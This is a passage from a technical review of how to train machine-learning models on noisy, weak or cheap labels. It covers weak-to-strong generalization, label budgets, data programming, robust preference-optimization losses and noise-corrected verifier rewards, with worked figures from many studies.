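Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, found a ceiling of this kind in medical imaging. They labelled images with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, and then trained smaller networks mostly on those labels. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. On tissue slides, six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters all levelled off between 0.841 and 0.865, so network size made little difference.

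Xu and colleagues also compared BiomedCLIP's labels with labels that had random errors at the same rate. BiomedCLIP's labels gave scores 0.09 to 0.11 lower on the tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on photographs of skin, but 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays with 15 possible findings. For the X-rays, BiomedCLIP judged only whether each image was normal or abnormal, which is informative about many related diseases at once. Systematic errors can therefore do less harm than random ones if they preserve a distinction that the task needs.

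### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

A small language model used as a labeller makes systematic errors, but a larger model trained on its labels won't necessarily copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

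(student − weak labeller) / (student trained on correct labels − weak labeller).

In a side experiment on ImageNet, the weak labeller was 56.6% accurate. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on the weak labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the labeller and the student trained on correct labels, or 42%.

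Students beat their labellers in almost every setting, but the size of the improvement depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labellers, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that the labels only have to bring out what the student learned in pretraining, which is also how the precision view accounts for small clean sets.

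More weak labels did not always help. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data, as it began to copy the labeller's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues had more success adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. For the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

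Burns and colleagues also varied the pattern of the errors while keeping the labels' accuracy fixed. In one experiment on science questions, the labeller used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student barely improved on those labels. When trained on labels flipped at random to give the same accuracy, it did much better than the labels. In another experiment, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, and students started copying the errors much sooner.

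Later work has mostly tried to explain when students improve on their teachers' labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories relied on a student with greater capacity than its teacher, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) or stopping training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that students can fail to improve on the labels when the teacher and the data have systematic biases, and proposes a remedy.

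Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, solve the simplest case exactly, where a student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels. Such a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, two groups of labellers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which labeller is better for a given student, so a team may still need some clean labels to choose among its noisy sources.

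### More solutions from a weaker model

The choice between few good examples and many poorer ones also arises when models write the training data. Developers often have a model write solutions to problems with known answers, keep those that reach the right answer, and fine-tune on them. They usually choose the strongest model their budget allows. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a weaker model would be a better use of the same compute. The compute needed to write a solution is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so Gemma2-9B can write three solutions for every one from Gemma2-27B.

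They compared the two sources on MATH (competition problems) and GSM-8K (primary-school word problems). The first two rows below compare the solutions that reached the right answer. The other rows compare the test accuracy of models fine-tuned on each source. All figures are relative to the result with Gemma2-27B's solutions.

| Result with Gemma2-9B's solutions | MATH, 3 against 1 | MATH, 30 against 10 | GSM-8K, 3 against 1 | GSM-8K, 30 against 10 |
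|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: problems solved at least once | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity: different correct solutions per problem | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B | +6% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2% | +1.5% | about equal |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

The weaker model's solutions also contained more false positives (right answers reached by wrong reasoning). One problem was to find the probability that three dice multiply to 180, which takes a five and two sixes. A generated solution wrongly used one, three and six but still reached the correct answer, 1/72. The false-positive rate was 7% higher for the weaker model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM-8K. Those figures come from a hand check of only 50 solutions per model, though a language model's ratings of 500 showed a similar trend.

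The trained models didn't seem to pick up the bad reasoning. Gemini-1.5-Pro, used as a judge, found wrong reasoning behind right answers about equally often whichever source a model had trained on. The weaker model's data had the advantage because there was more of it; when each source supplied just one solution per problem, the stronger model's data was better. Among the weaker model's solutions, training on all the correct ones from 30 attempts worked better than keeping just one per problem. Keeping one still worked better than making a single attempt, which left more problems unsolved.

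The gains were larger with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At August 2024 prices, 35 Flash solutions cost as much as one Pro solution. The 35 Flash solutions per problem covered 81% of the MATH problems, against 61% for the single Pro solution. Compared with training on the Pro solutions, training on the Flash solutions improved accuracy by 31.6% for Gemma-7B, 14.4% for Gemma2-9B and 10.9% for Gemma2-27B. Training on only five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost of one Pro solution, still improved accuracy by 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%, respectively.

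These comparisons all used an answer key, which removed most of the weaker model's mistakes before training. Bansal and colleagues repeated them on MATH without the key. More than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma2 model then had wrong answers, and using a language model as judge lowered that to about 25%. With or without the judge, the stronger model's data was now slightly better. Flash's data still beat Pro's, but with no filtering, two of the three trained models did better when trained on five Flash solutions per problem than on 35. Results on programming were also mixed. When the weaker model supplied 30 solutions per problem and the stronger model 10, Gemma-7B did better on the stronger model's programs and Gemma2-9B on the weaker model's. Extra solutions seem to help most reliably when an easy, accurate check can remove the wrong ones.

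*SwS* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on new mathematics problems, with reference answers from a teacher model that was generally less accurate than the student. The student still improved, but only after a filter removed the problems on which the two models consistently disagreed. This supports the idea that a weaker model's labels can improve a stronger one, but the experiment didn't compare label sources at equal compute, so it doesn't show that such labels are the best use of a compute budget.

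## The case for letting the budget decide

On a third view, the right mix of clean and weak labels depends on what each kind costs and on how much more the model can learn from the labels it already has. For the same task, a team with $50 may do best to buy only cheap, weak labels, and a team with $5,000 only clean ones. Most of the evidence on mixing labels comes from fine-tuning, whereas in pretraining the scarce resource is compute rather than money for labels.

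### What the next dollar buys

The size of the budget matters because real labellers make systematic errors, which don't average out. If the errors were random, a label that is right 75% of the time would be worth about a quarter of a clean one when the signal is weak, so at a tenth of the price it would be the better buy at any budget.

In the previous section's example, an estimate of the share of good forum posts from *n* weak labels had a squared error of about *b*² + *s*²/*n*, with a bias *b* of 0.05 and *s* = 0.5. Suppose these weak labels cost $0.10 each, and unbiased clean ones cost $1. The team makes one estimate from each set and averages the two, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. The squared error *E* of the average is then given by

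1/*E* = *n*ᵥ / (*b*²*n*ᵥ + *s*²) + *n*ₖ / *s*²,

where *n*ᵥ is the number of weak labels and *n*ₖ the number of clean ones. The first weak label adds almost as much as a clean one, at a tenth of the price. Each further weak label adds less, because the bias doesn't shrink, whereas every clean label adds the same amount. The price advantage runs out at *n*ᵥ = (√10 − 1)*s*²/*b*², or about 216 labels. The team should therefore spend its first $22 on weak labels and everything after that on clean ones. With $90 to spend, this gives a squared error of 0.0018, compared with 0.0028 for either kind alone. In practice, the team would need some clean labels just to estimate *b*.

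Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern when fine-tuning language models. They describe three regimes, which depend on whether the team can afford enough labels for training to come close to convergence, the point where more labels of the same kind barely improve the model:

- In the quantity-dominant regime, the team can't afford enough labels of either kind. The next dollar is best spent on weak labels, since ten of them still teach the model more than one clean label.
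- In the mixed regime, the team can afford enough weak labels but not enough clean ones. Once the weak labels have taught the model most of what they can, the next dollar is better spent on a clean label.
- In the quality-dominant regime, the team can afford enough clean labels to do without weak ones, and should buy only clean ones.

### The regimes in an experiment

Mallen and Belrose used two-class versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. For each task, they fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen-1.5, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples and used its predictions as weak labels. They trained the student, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of clean ones, ending each stage when results on held-out examples stopped improving. A clean label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10, in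 an invented currency, and the held-out examples counted towards the budget.

The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks, and the share of weak labels that achieved it. The last two columns give approximate numbers of labels, calculated from these rounded shares.

| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 1.0 | 650 | 0 |
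| $257 | 77% | 0.9 | 1,220 | 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | 420 | 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0.0 | 0 | 4,100 |

The shares are measured in labels rather than dollars. With a budget of $257, nine labels in ten are weak, but about half the money goes to clean ones. At $1,025, the weak labels cost only about $42. The accuracy gained per dollar also falls steeply as the budget grows. An extra $100 adds about 3.6 points between the first two budgets, 0.7 between the next two and 0.2 between the last two.

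The case for mixing clean and weak labels is strong at a budget of $257 but weak at $1,025. A second set of results, with weak labels priced at $0.50 instead of $0.10, helps show this. At $1,025, the best choice at the higher price was to buy only clean labels, which gave 80%. That result doesn't depend on the price of weak labels, so the mixture with $0.10 labels beat clean labels alone by about 2 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. At $257, no combination with $0.50 labels did better than 63%, so clean labels alone can't have done better either, while the mixture with $0.10 labels reached 77%.

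This may also be why Mallen and Belrose's results differ slightly on where the clean-only regime begins. In their chart, which averages over five tasks, it begins at about $1,024. In their table, the three-task average is still higher with some weak labels at $1,025.

### What moves the boundaries

Larger students needed fewer clean labels. Mallen and Belrose compared three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Between 256 and 1,024 clean examples were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, but not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 clean examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so it was in the clean-only regime from the start. Its size may not be the reason, because OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions,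 while the two Llama models had only been pretrained.

Mixing in clean labels helped less when the weak labels came from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, because these weak labels were better and training on them alone gave better results.

Prompting also helped the student use its labels. Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples in front of each question, during both training and testing. Accuracy rose from 70% to 75% at $65 and from 82% to 84% at $1,025, but didn't change at $257. The results depended heavily on the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning, but hardly at all on whether the examples in the prompt were labelled correctly.

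After the weak stage, they also tried buying clean labels for the examples the student was least certain about, those where it gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but made no difference at the larger budgets. Choosing examples this way also forces the team to stop training and wait for labels. The confidence term that had worked well for Burns and colleagues in weak-to-strong training didn't help here.

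The dollar figures don't transfer to other projects. They are based on invented prices and leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeller, which would cost $8,000 at the stated price. Each set of weak labels came from a single model, so its errors may be more alike than those of a group of people. The tasks all have two classes and resemble text that is common in pretraining, which makes it easy to bring out the model's knowledge with a few labels. Mallen and Belrose also note that they didn't test how to reach reliability above 99%, where clean labels could matter more because they settle the difficult cases.

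### Tests with real prices

Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, derive a rule for switching between sources during training. They divide training into stages, each of which halves the squared distance to the best solution. A source is usable only if its bias is small compared with the remaining distance *R*. For one training method, and with the problem suitably scaled, the condition is

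bias ≤ √3 × *R* / 72.

Among the usable sources, the rule picks the one that completes the stage at the lowest cost. The test used a data set of job candidates, with language models filling in missing values before a linear regression. At *R* = 200, the limit is 4.8, and most of the cheap options, which use GPT-5.4 Nano, meet it. At *R* = 100, the limit is 2.4, which excludes those options and makes GPT-5.6 Luna the cheapest choice. At *R* = 80, it is 1.9, and only an average of two Claude models meets it. The experiment used a less strict version of the limit, and switching sources cost about $72, compared with about $240 for using the best source throughout. This supports the idea that cheap labels are most useful early in training. However, the proof covers only problems with a single, well-defined optimum, which fine-tuning a language model doesn't have.

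In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested the regimes on chatbot training. They estimated that a human preference label costs $1.30. Synthetic examples cost one to two cents each. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two possible replies, and a larger model chose between them. The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one source or the other, and had another language model compare the results with reference answers.

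Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more sometimes did harm. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only on helpfulness, for two of the three models. On summarising posts, human data never matched the best synthetic result. These results confirm that a team with little money should buy cheap labels, and that buying more of them soon stops helping much. They are weaker evidence for a clean-only regime, partly because language models produced both the synthetic labels and the final scores, which may favour synthetic data.

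The regimes also assume that the more expensive labels are more accurate. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers' labels cost about 8 cents each, and GPT-5.2's a tenth of a cent. With 3,800 labels from each source, GPT-5.2's were about as good for training or better, probably because only one worker had labelled each comment and workers often disagreed. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, three of the four classifiers beat their counterparts trained on the 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The fourth did worse than it had with 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels. However, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels made more of their mistakes with high confidence, so a moderator who checks only doubtful cases would miss more errors.

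### Whether mixing works

Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on a mixture of human and synthetic data, combined in a single training run. Human labels took 95% to 99% of the money. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. For one model's summaries, they won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. But on helpfulness, even with 95% of the money spent on human labels, synthetic examples outnumbered human ones by about seven to one. Mallen and Belrose's student model trained on the clean labels last, so weak labels couldn't outweigh them.

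Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that small amounts of human data helped even in a single training run. They trained a model to check claims against a text and to answer questions about it, replacing human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number fixed. Replacing 90% of the human examples usually reduced performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. With 5,000 examples in total, including just 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

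They then estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. The median estimate was 237 on one set of claims and 16,905 on another, or about 1 and 85 synthetic examples for each human one. Banerjee and colleagues' price ratios were about 130 to 1 for helpfulness and 67 to 1 for summaries. If those prices applied to the second set of claims, human examples would be the better buy at 67 to 1 but not at 130 to 1. To choose between them, a team needs to know both the prices and how many synthetic examples match a human one on its own task.

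Mixing human and machine labels can work much better when people correct the machine's likely mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label which of two answers people would prefer, then trained a reward model on those labels. They reversed the labels the reward model disagreed with most strongly, replaced the next most doubtful group with human labels, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. On a set of chatbot conversations, this raised the accuracy of the predicted preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the examples.

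| Labels used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6% human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% |
| Human only | 55.7% |

The gain depended on how the human labels were used in training. Xu and colleagues repeated each human-labelled example several times and left out many doubtful machine labels. Accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with these two steps and 75.8% without them. Human labels had little effect when machine labels greatly outnumbered them, which may also explain why Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures did poorly.

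Choosing what to label doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of picking the most informative comments, and none reliably beat picking at random, perhaps because they had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration. In an earlier study, *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared ways to divide a budget of 12,000 crowd labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, then adding two more labels to each of the 1,000 most suspicious. Compared with 12,000 single labels, the best version of this method raised average scores by only 0.1 points at detecting offensive posts and 0.4 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. There was little to gain, since even 12,000 examples with carefully aggregated labels improved the scores by only 0.5 and 0.9 points.

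## The case for weighting doubtful labels instead of discarding them

A team that sets a threshold of 0.9 keeps a document that scores 0.91 and discards one that scores 0.89. In the invented pool, 600 documents score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 320 of them are good. With a threshold of 0.9, the team loses those 320. With a threshold of 0.7, it also trains on the other 280 as if they were as reliable as the highest-scoring documents. With weighting, the team can keep all 600 and give each label an influence that reflects how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is hard to estimate, usually with few or no correct labels to check against.

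### Rules that vote

Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates how accurate each labelling rule is from how often the rules agree on the same examples. *Pairwise Feedback for Data Programming* (Boecking and Dubrawski, 2019) describes the basic method. Each rule votes for a class or abstains. A statistical model treats the true class as unknown and estimates the rules' accuracies from their votes. It then computes the probability of each class for each example, and the final model trains on those probabilities.

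Suppose rules A, B and C each vote "good" or "bad" on every document in a pool that is half good. They make their mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad documents. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the values of 2 × accuracy − 1 for A, B and C, so a perfect rule scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. A and B then agree with probability (1 + *ab*)/2, and the same formula applies to the other pairs.

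| Pair | Observed agreement | Implied product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66% | *ab* = 0.32 |
| A and C | 58% | *ac* = 0.16 |
| B and C | 54% | *bc* = 0.08 |

So *a*² = *ab* × *ac* / *bc* = 0.64. If the rules do better than chance, *a* is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which requires no hand-labeled documents, gives 70% for B and 60% for C.

If A votes "good" on a document while B and C vote "bad", a majority vote would label it bad. But these votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if the document is good and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is bad, so the probability that it is good is 0.108/0.150, or 72%. The final model's loss on it is 0.72 times the loss for "good" plus 0.28 times the loss for "bad". If all three rules vote "good", the probability rises to 97%, and the document has about twice as much influence as in the first case on a model that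 initially gives "good" a probability of 50%.

The calculation fails when rules make the same mistakes. If B and C search for overlapping keywords, they might agree on 74% of documents instead of 54%, with their accuracies unchanged. The formula would then put A's accuracy at 66% and B's at 99%, and B would outvote A, the best rule. Users can specify which rules depend on one another, and later methods estimate these dependencies from the votes.

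Boecking and Dubrawski tested the method on 4,177 posts from five newsgroups, with 16 keyword rules that each found between 4% and 61% of the posts in their class. Data programming labelled 56.5% of the posts correctly, compared with 46.9% for a majority vote. Adding links between posts with similar wording raised this to 76.0%, because the method could then use evidence from neighbouring posts to label those with few votes or none. Lang and colleagues' cut statistic discards labels using the same assumption about neighbours that Boecking and Dubrawski used to keep them. Boecking and Dubrawski measured only the accuracy of the labels, not that of a model trained on them. Lang and colleagues did train models, and discarding labels usually helped however they combined the votes, so a cut-off can still help when the voting method is better.

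### Replacing the cut-off with a curve

A model can also label examples itself, with its own confidence as the measure of doubt. FixMatch, a widely used method of this kind, trains only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95. SoftMatch, published in 2023, keeps every prediction and gives one with confidence *p* the weight

exp(−(*p* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)) if *p* is below *μ*, and 1 otherwise,

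where *μ* and *σ* are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the model's confidence. With *μ* at 0.8 and *σ* at 0.1, a prediction at 0.7 has a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.6 a weight of 0.14. FixMatch would discard both. The curve moves as the model becomes more confident, so training can use many labels early on without giving the same weight to poor ones later. However, a confident mistake still gets full weight.

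### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Suppose a team knows that a fraction *e* of its labels are wrong, but not which ones. It can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. The method is easiest to see in preference training. DPO (direct preference optimization), a common method, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss on a pair is

−log *σ*(*m*), with *σ*(*m*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)),

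where the margin *m* measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. From here on, *σ* is this function and not a standard deviation.

Let *T* be the loss with the two answers in their true order, and *R* the loss with them reversed. The team wants a corrected loss that averages to *T*. Call it *T*′ when the label is right and *R*′ when the label is wrong. The same formula has to work whichever answer is better, which gives two equations:

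(1 − *e*)*T*′ + *eR*′ = *T*

(1 − *e*)*R*′ + *eT*′ = *R*

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − *e*, the bottom one by *e*, and subtracting gives *T*′ = [(1 − *e*)*T* − *eR*]/(1 − 2*e*). The team cannot see which order is true, so it applies the formula to the order on the label:

corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × *L*(order as labelled) − *e* × *L*(reversed order)] / (1 − 2*e*).

This is the loss in robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024. It is unbiased: over right and wrong labels together, the *R* terms cancel and leave [(1 − *e*)² − *e*²]*T*/(1 − 2*e*), which equals *T*. The price is variance. The corrected losses for a right and a wrong label differ by (*T* − *R*)/(1 − 2*e*), so the variance is *e*(1 − *e*)(*T* − *R*)²/(1 − 2*e*)². Here is a pair with a true margin of 2, for which *T* is 0.13 and *R* is 2.13:

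| Flip rate *e* | Corrected loss, label right | Corrected loss, label wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | −3.87 | 6.13 | 0.13 | 4.90 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, the corrected loss averages close to 0.13 only over a large number of pairs. At 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. A model can also lower the corrected loss without limit by raising the margin on every pair as labelled, including the mislabelled ones, so the correction doesn't stop the model from memorising its labels.

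Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, looks similar but works differently. It adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

smoothed loss = (1 − *e*) × *L*(order as labelled) + *e* × *L*(reversed order).

Suppose one answer is definitely better and *e* is 0.2. Plain DPO would settle at 80% confidence in the better answer, because that is how often the labels are correct. Smoothing would settle at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Smoothing limits how far any single label can push the model, but it moves the average further from the truth. Robust DPO moves the average back towards the truth.

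All three losses still favour the better answer if there is enough data. Im and Li proved a version of this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) for DPO and related losses without any correction. Under their assumptions about the model's internal features, ranking errors stay close to zero when preferred and rejected answers are well separated and the flip rate is below a threshold, which approaches one half as the number of pairs grows. The number of pairs needed rises steeply when the answers are harder to separate or the flip rate is close to one half.

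### How noisy preference data is

Published estimates of the flip rate vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public data sets. The last column applies the formula from the case for recall, in which a noisy label is worth (1 − 2*e*)² of a clean one when the signal is weak.

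| Data set | Labelled by | Examples | Flagged | Labels worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% | 1.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% | 1.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% | 21 |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% | about 500 |

These figures are rough because a flagged label may record an unusual taste or a close call rather than a mistake, and consistent mistakes can go unflagged. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% label noise for HH-RLHF. At 25%, it would take four labels to match one clean label, instead of the 21 implied by Pan and colleagues' figure.

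### Results in preference training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared these losses and added one of their own, UDPO. Instead of removing the noise from the loss, UDPO adds it to the prediction. Up to a constant, the loss is

−log[(1 − *e*)*σ*(*m*) + *eσ*(−*m*)],

so the model learns to predict the label it will see, flips included. In effect, this weights each pair by how plausible its label is. With *e* at 0.2, a pair whose label contradicts the model by a margin of 5 has about a fiftieth of the influence it would have under plain DPO.

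The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on dialogues from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts after reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's answer after preference training to its answer before.

| Loss | Dialogue: 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
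| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing did no better than DPO overall, as the derivation suggests. Robust DPO and UDPO did far better, especially at 40%. But IPO, which aims for a fixed margin and uses no error rate, also beat DPO in every column and did as well as robust DPO on the unaltered summaries. On UltraFeedback, with two 8-billion-parameter models, IPO and robust DPO scored within a point of each other. So some of the improvement over DPO comes from a loss that resists overconfidence rather than from knowing the error rate. The subtraction formula did little for separate reward models. It raised the average win rate from 75.5% to 75.7%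 with Llama-3.2-3B, and from 63.9% to 65.9% with a smaller Qwen model. The equivalent of UDPO reached 79.4% and 70.1%.

### Correcting rewards

In reinforcement learning, the same approach corrects a verifier's verdicts. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and *g* the share of right answers that it rejects. With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so errors shrink the gap from 1 to 1 − *f* − *g*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that under random errors the model still improves on its starting point but settles at a lower accuracy than it would without them. This is because training also penalizes moving away from the original model, and the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty.

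Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two corrections. The backward correction undoes the shrinkage:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition problems. With these error rates, the correction assigns 1.32 to an accepted answer and −0.67 to a rejected one, so that right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they should. The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes noisy as their sum approaches 1.

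The forward correction requires only *g*. It reweights each answer so that the average update points in the right direction. For example, if accepted answers have a weight of *g* and rejected ones a weight of *g* − 1, right answers average (1 − *g*)*g* + *g*(*g* − 1), which is 0, and wrong ones average −(1 − *f* − *g*). Training only needs right answers to have a higher average than wrong ones, so the direction is correct whenever *f* + *g* is below 1. The formula also never divides by a small number, which makes this version steadier when the verifier is poor. To estimate *g* during training, Cai and colleagues had a small model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections.

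GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Researchers therefore apply both corrections after that step.

The gains were larger when researchers introduced the errors themselves than with real verifiers. When an artificial checker rejected right answers because of their format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code, but they trained without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping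 in a short test with artificial errors raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points, so some of the gain may depend on leaving it out.

### A poor verifier as a vote weight

The clearest comparison of weighting with discarding comes from training without an answer key, where a model's most common answer serves as the key. If that answer is wrong, training rewards the mistake and makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a check. A small language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it, and the solution passes if the program's output matches its answer. A solution that passes gets several votes, typically five, and every other solution keeps one.

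The check performed poorly, with precision of 25.0% to 39.4% and recall of 40.7% to 59.1% across three models. But precision depends on the share of solutions that are correct, and most of these were wrong. For the model with 25.0% precision, the published figures imply that only about 13% of its solutions were correct. Its correct solutions passed the check 52% of the time, compared with about 24% for its wrong ones, so passing was still evidence that a solution was correct.

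Suppose 20 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 14 give the right one, and that 5 of the wrong solutions and 7 of the right ones pass the program's check. A plain vote chooses the wrong answer by 20 to 14. If each passing solution counts as five votes and each failing one as one, the right answer wins by 42 to 40. On another question, 12 solutions share the right answer, but the program rejects all of them and passes one wrong solution. A filter that counts only passing solutions would choose that solution's answer as the label, while the weighted vote chooses the right answer by 12 to 5.

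The weighted vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, though several of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 20.8%. The exact weight hardly mattered, since a weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of a weight of 5. Counting only the solutions that passed verification made results worse. With verification, 16 solutions per question beat plain voting with 64 and took about 60% less computation. On logic puzzles, where a solver program checked the solutions, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, and the weighted vote raised it to 78.5%.

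Weighting labels still requires some evidence of which ones are correct. When Liao and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter verifier that could barely write code, the resulting labels were less stable than those from plain voting.

### When the error rate is wrong or depends on content

The corrected losses are only as good as the error rate that goes into them. If a team assumes a rate *h* and the true rate is *e*, the average of the robust DPO loss is

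[(1 − *e* − *h*)*T* + (*e* − *h*)*R*] / (1 − 2*h*).

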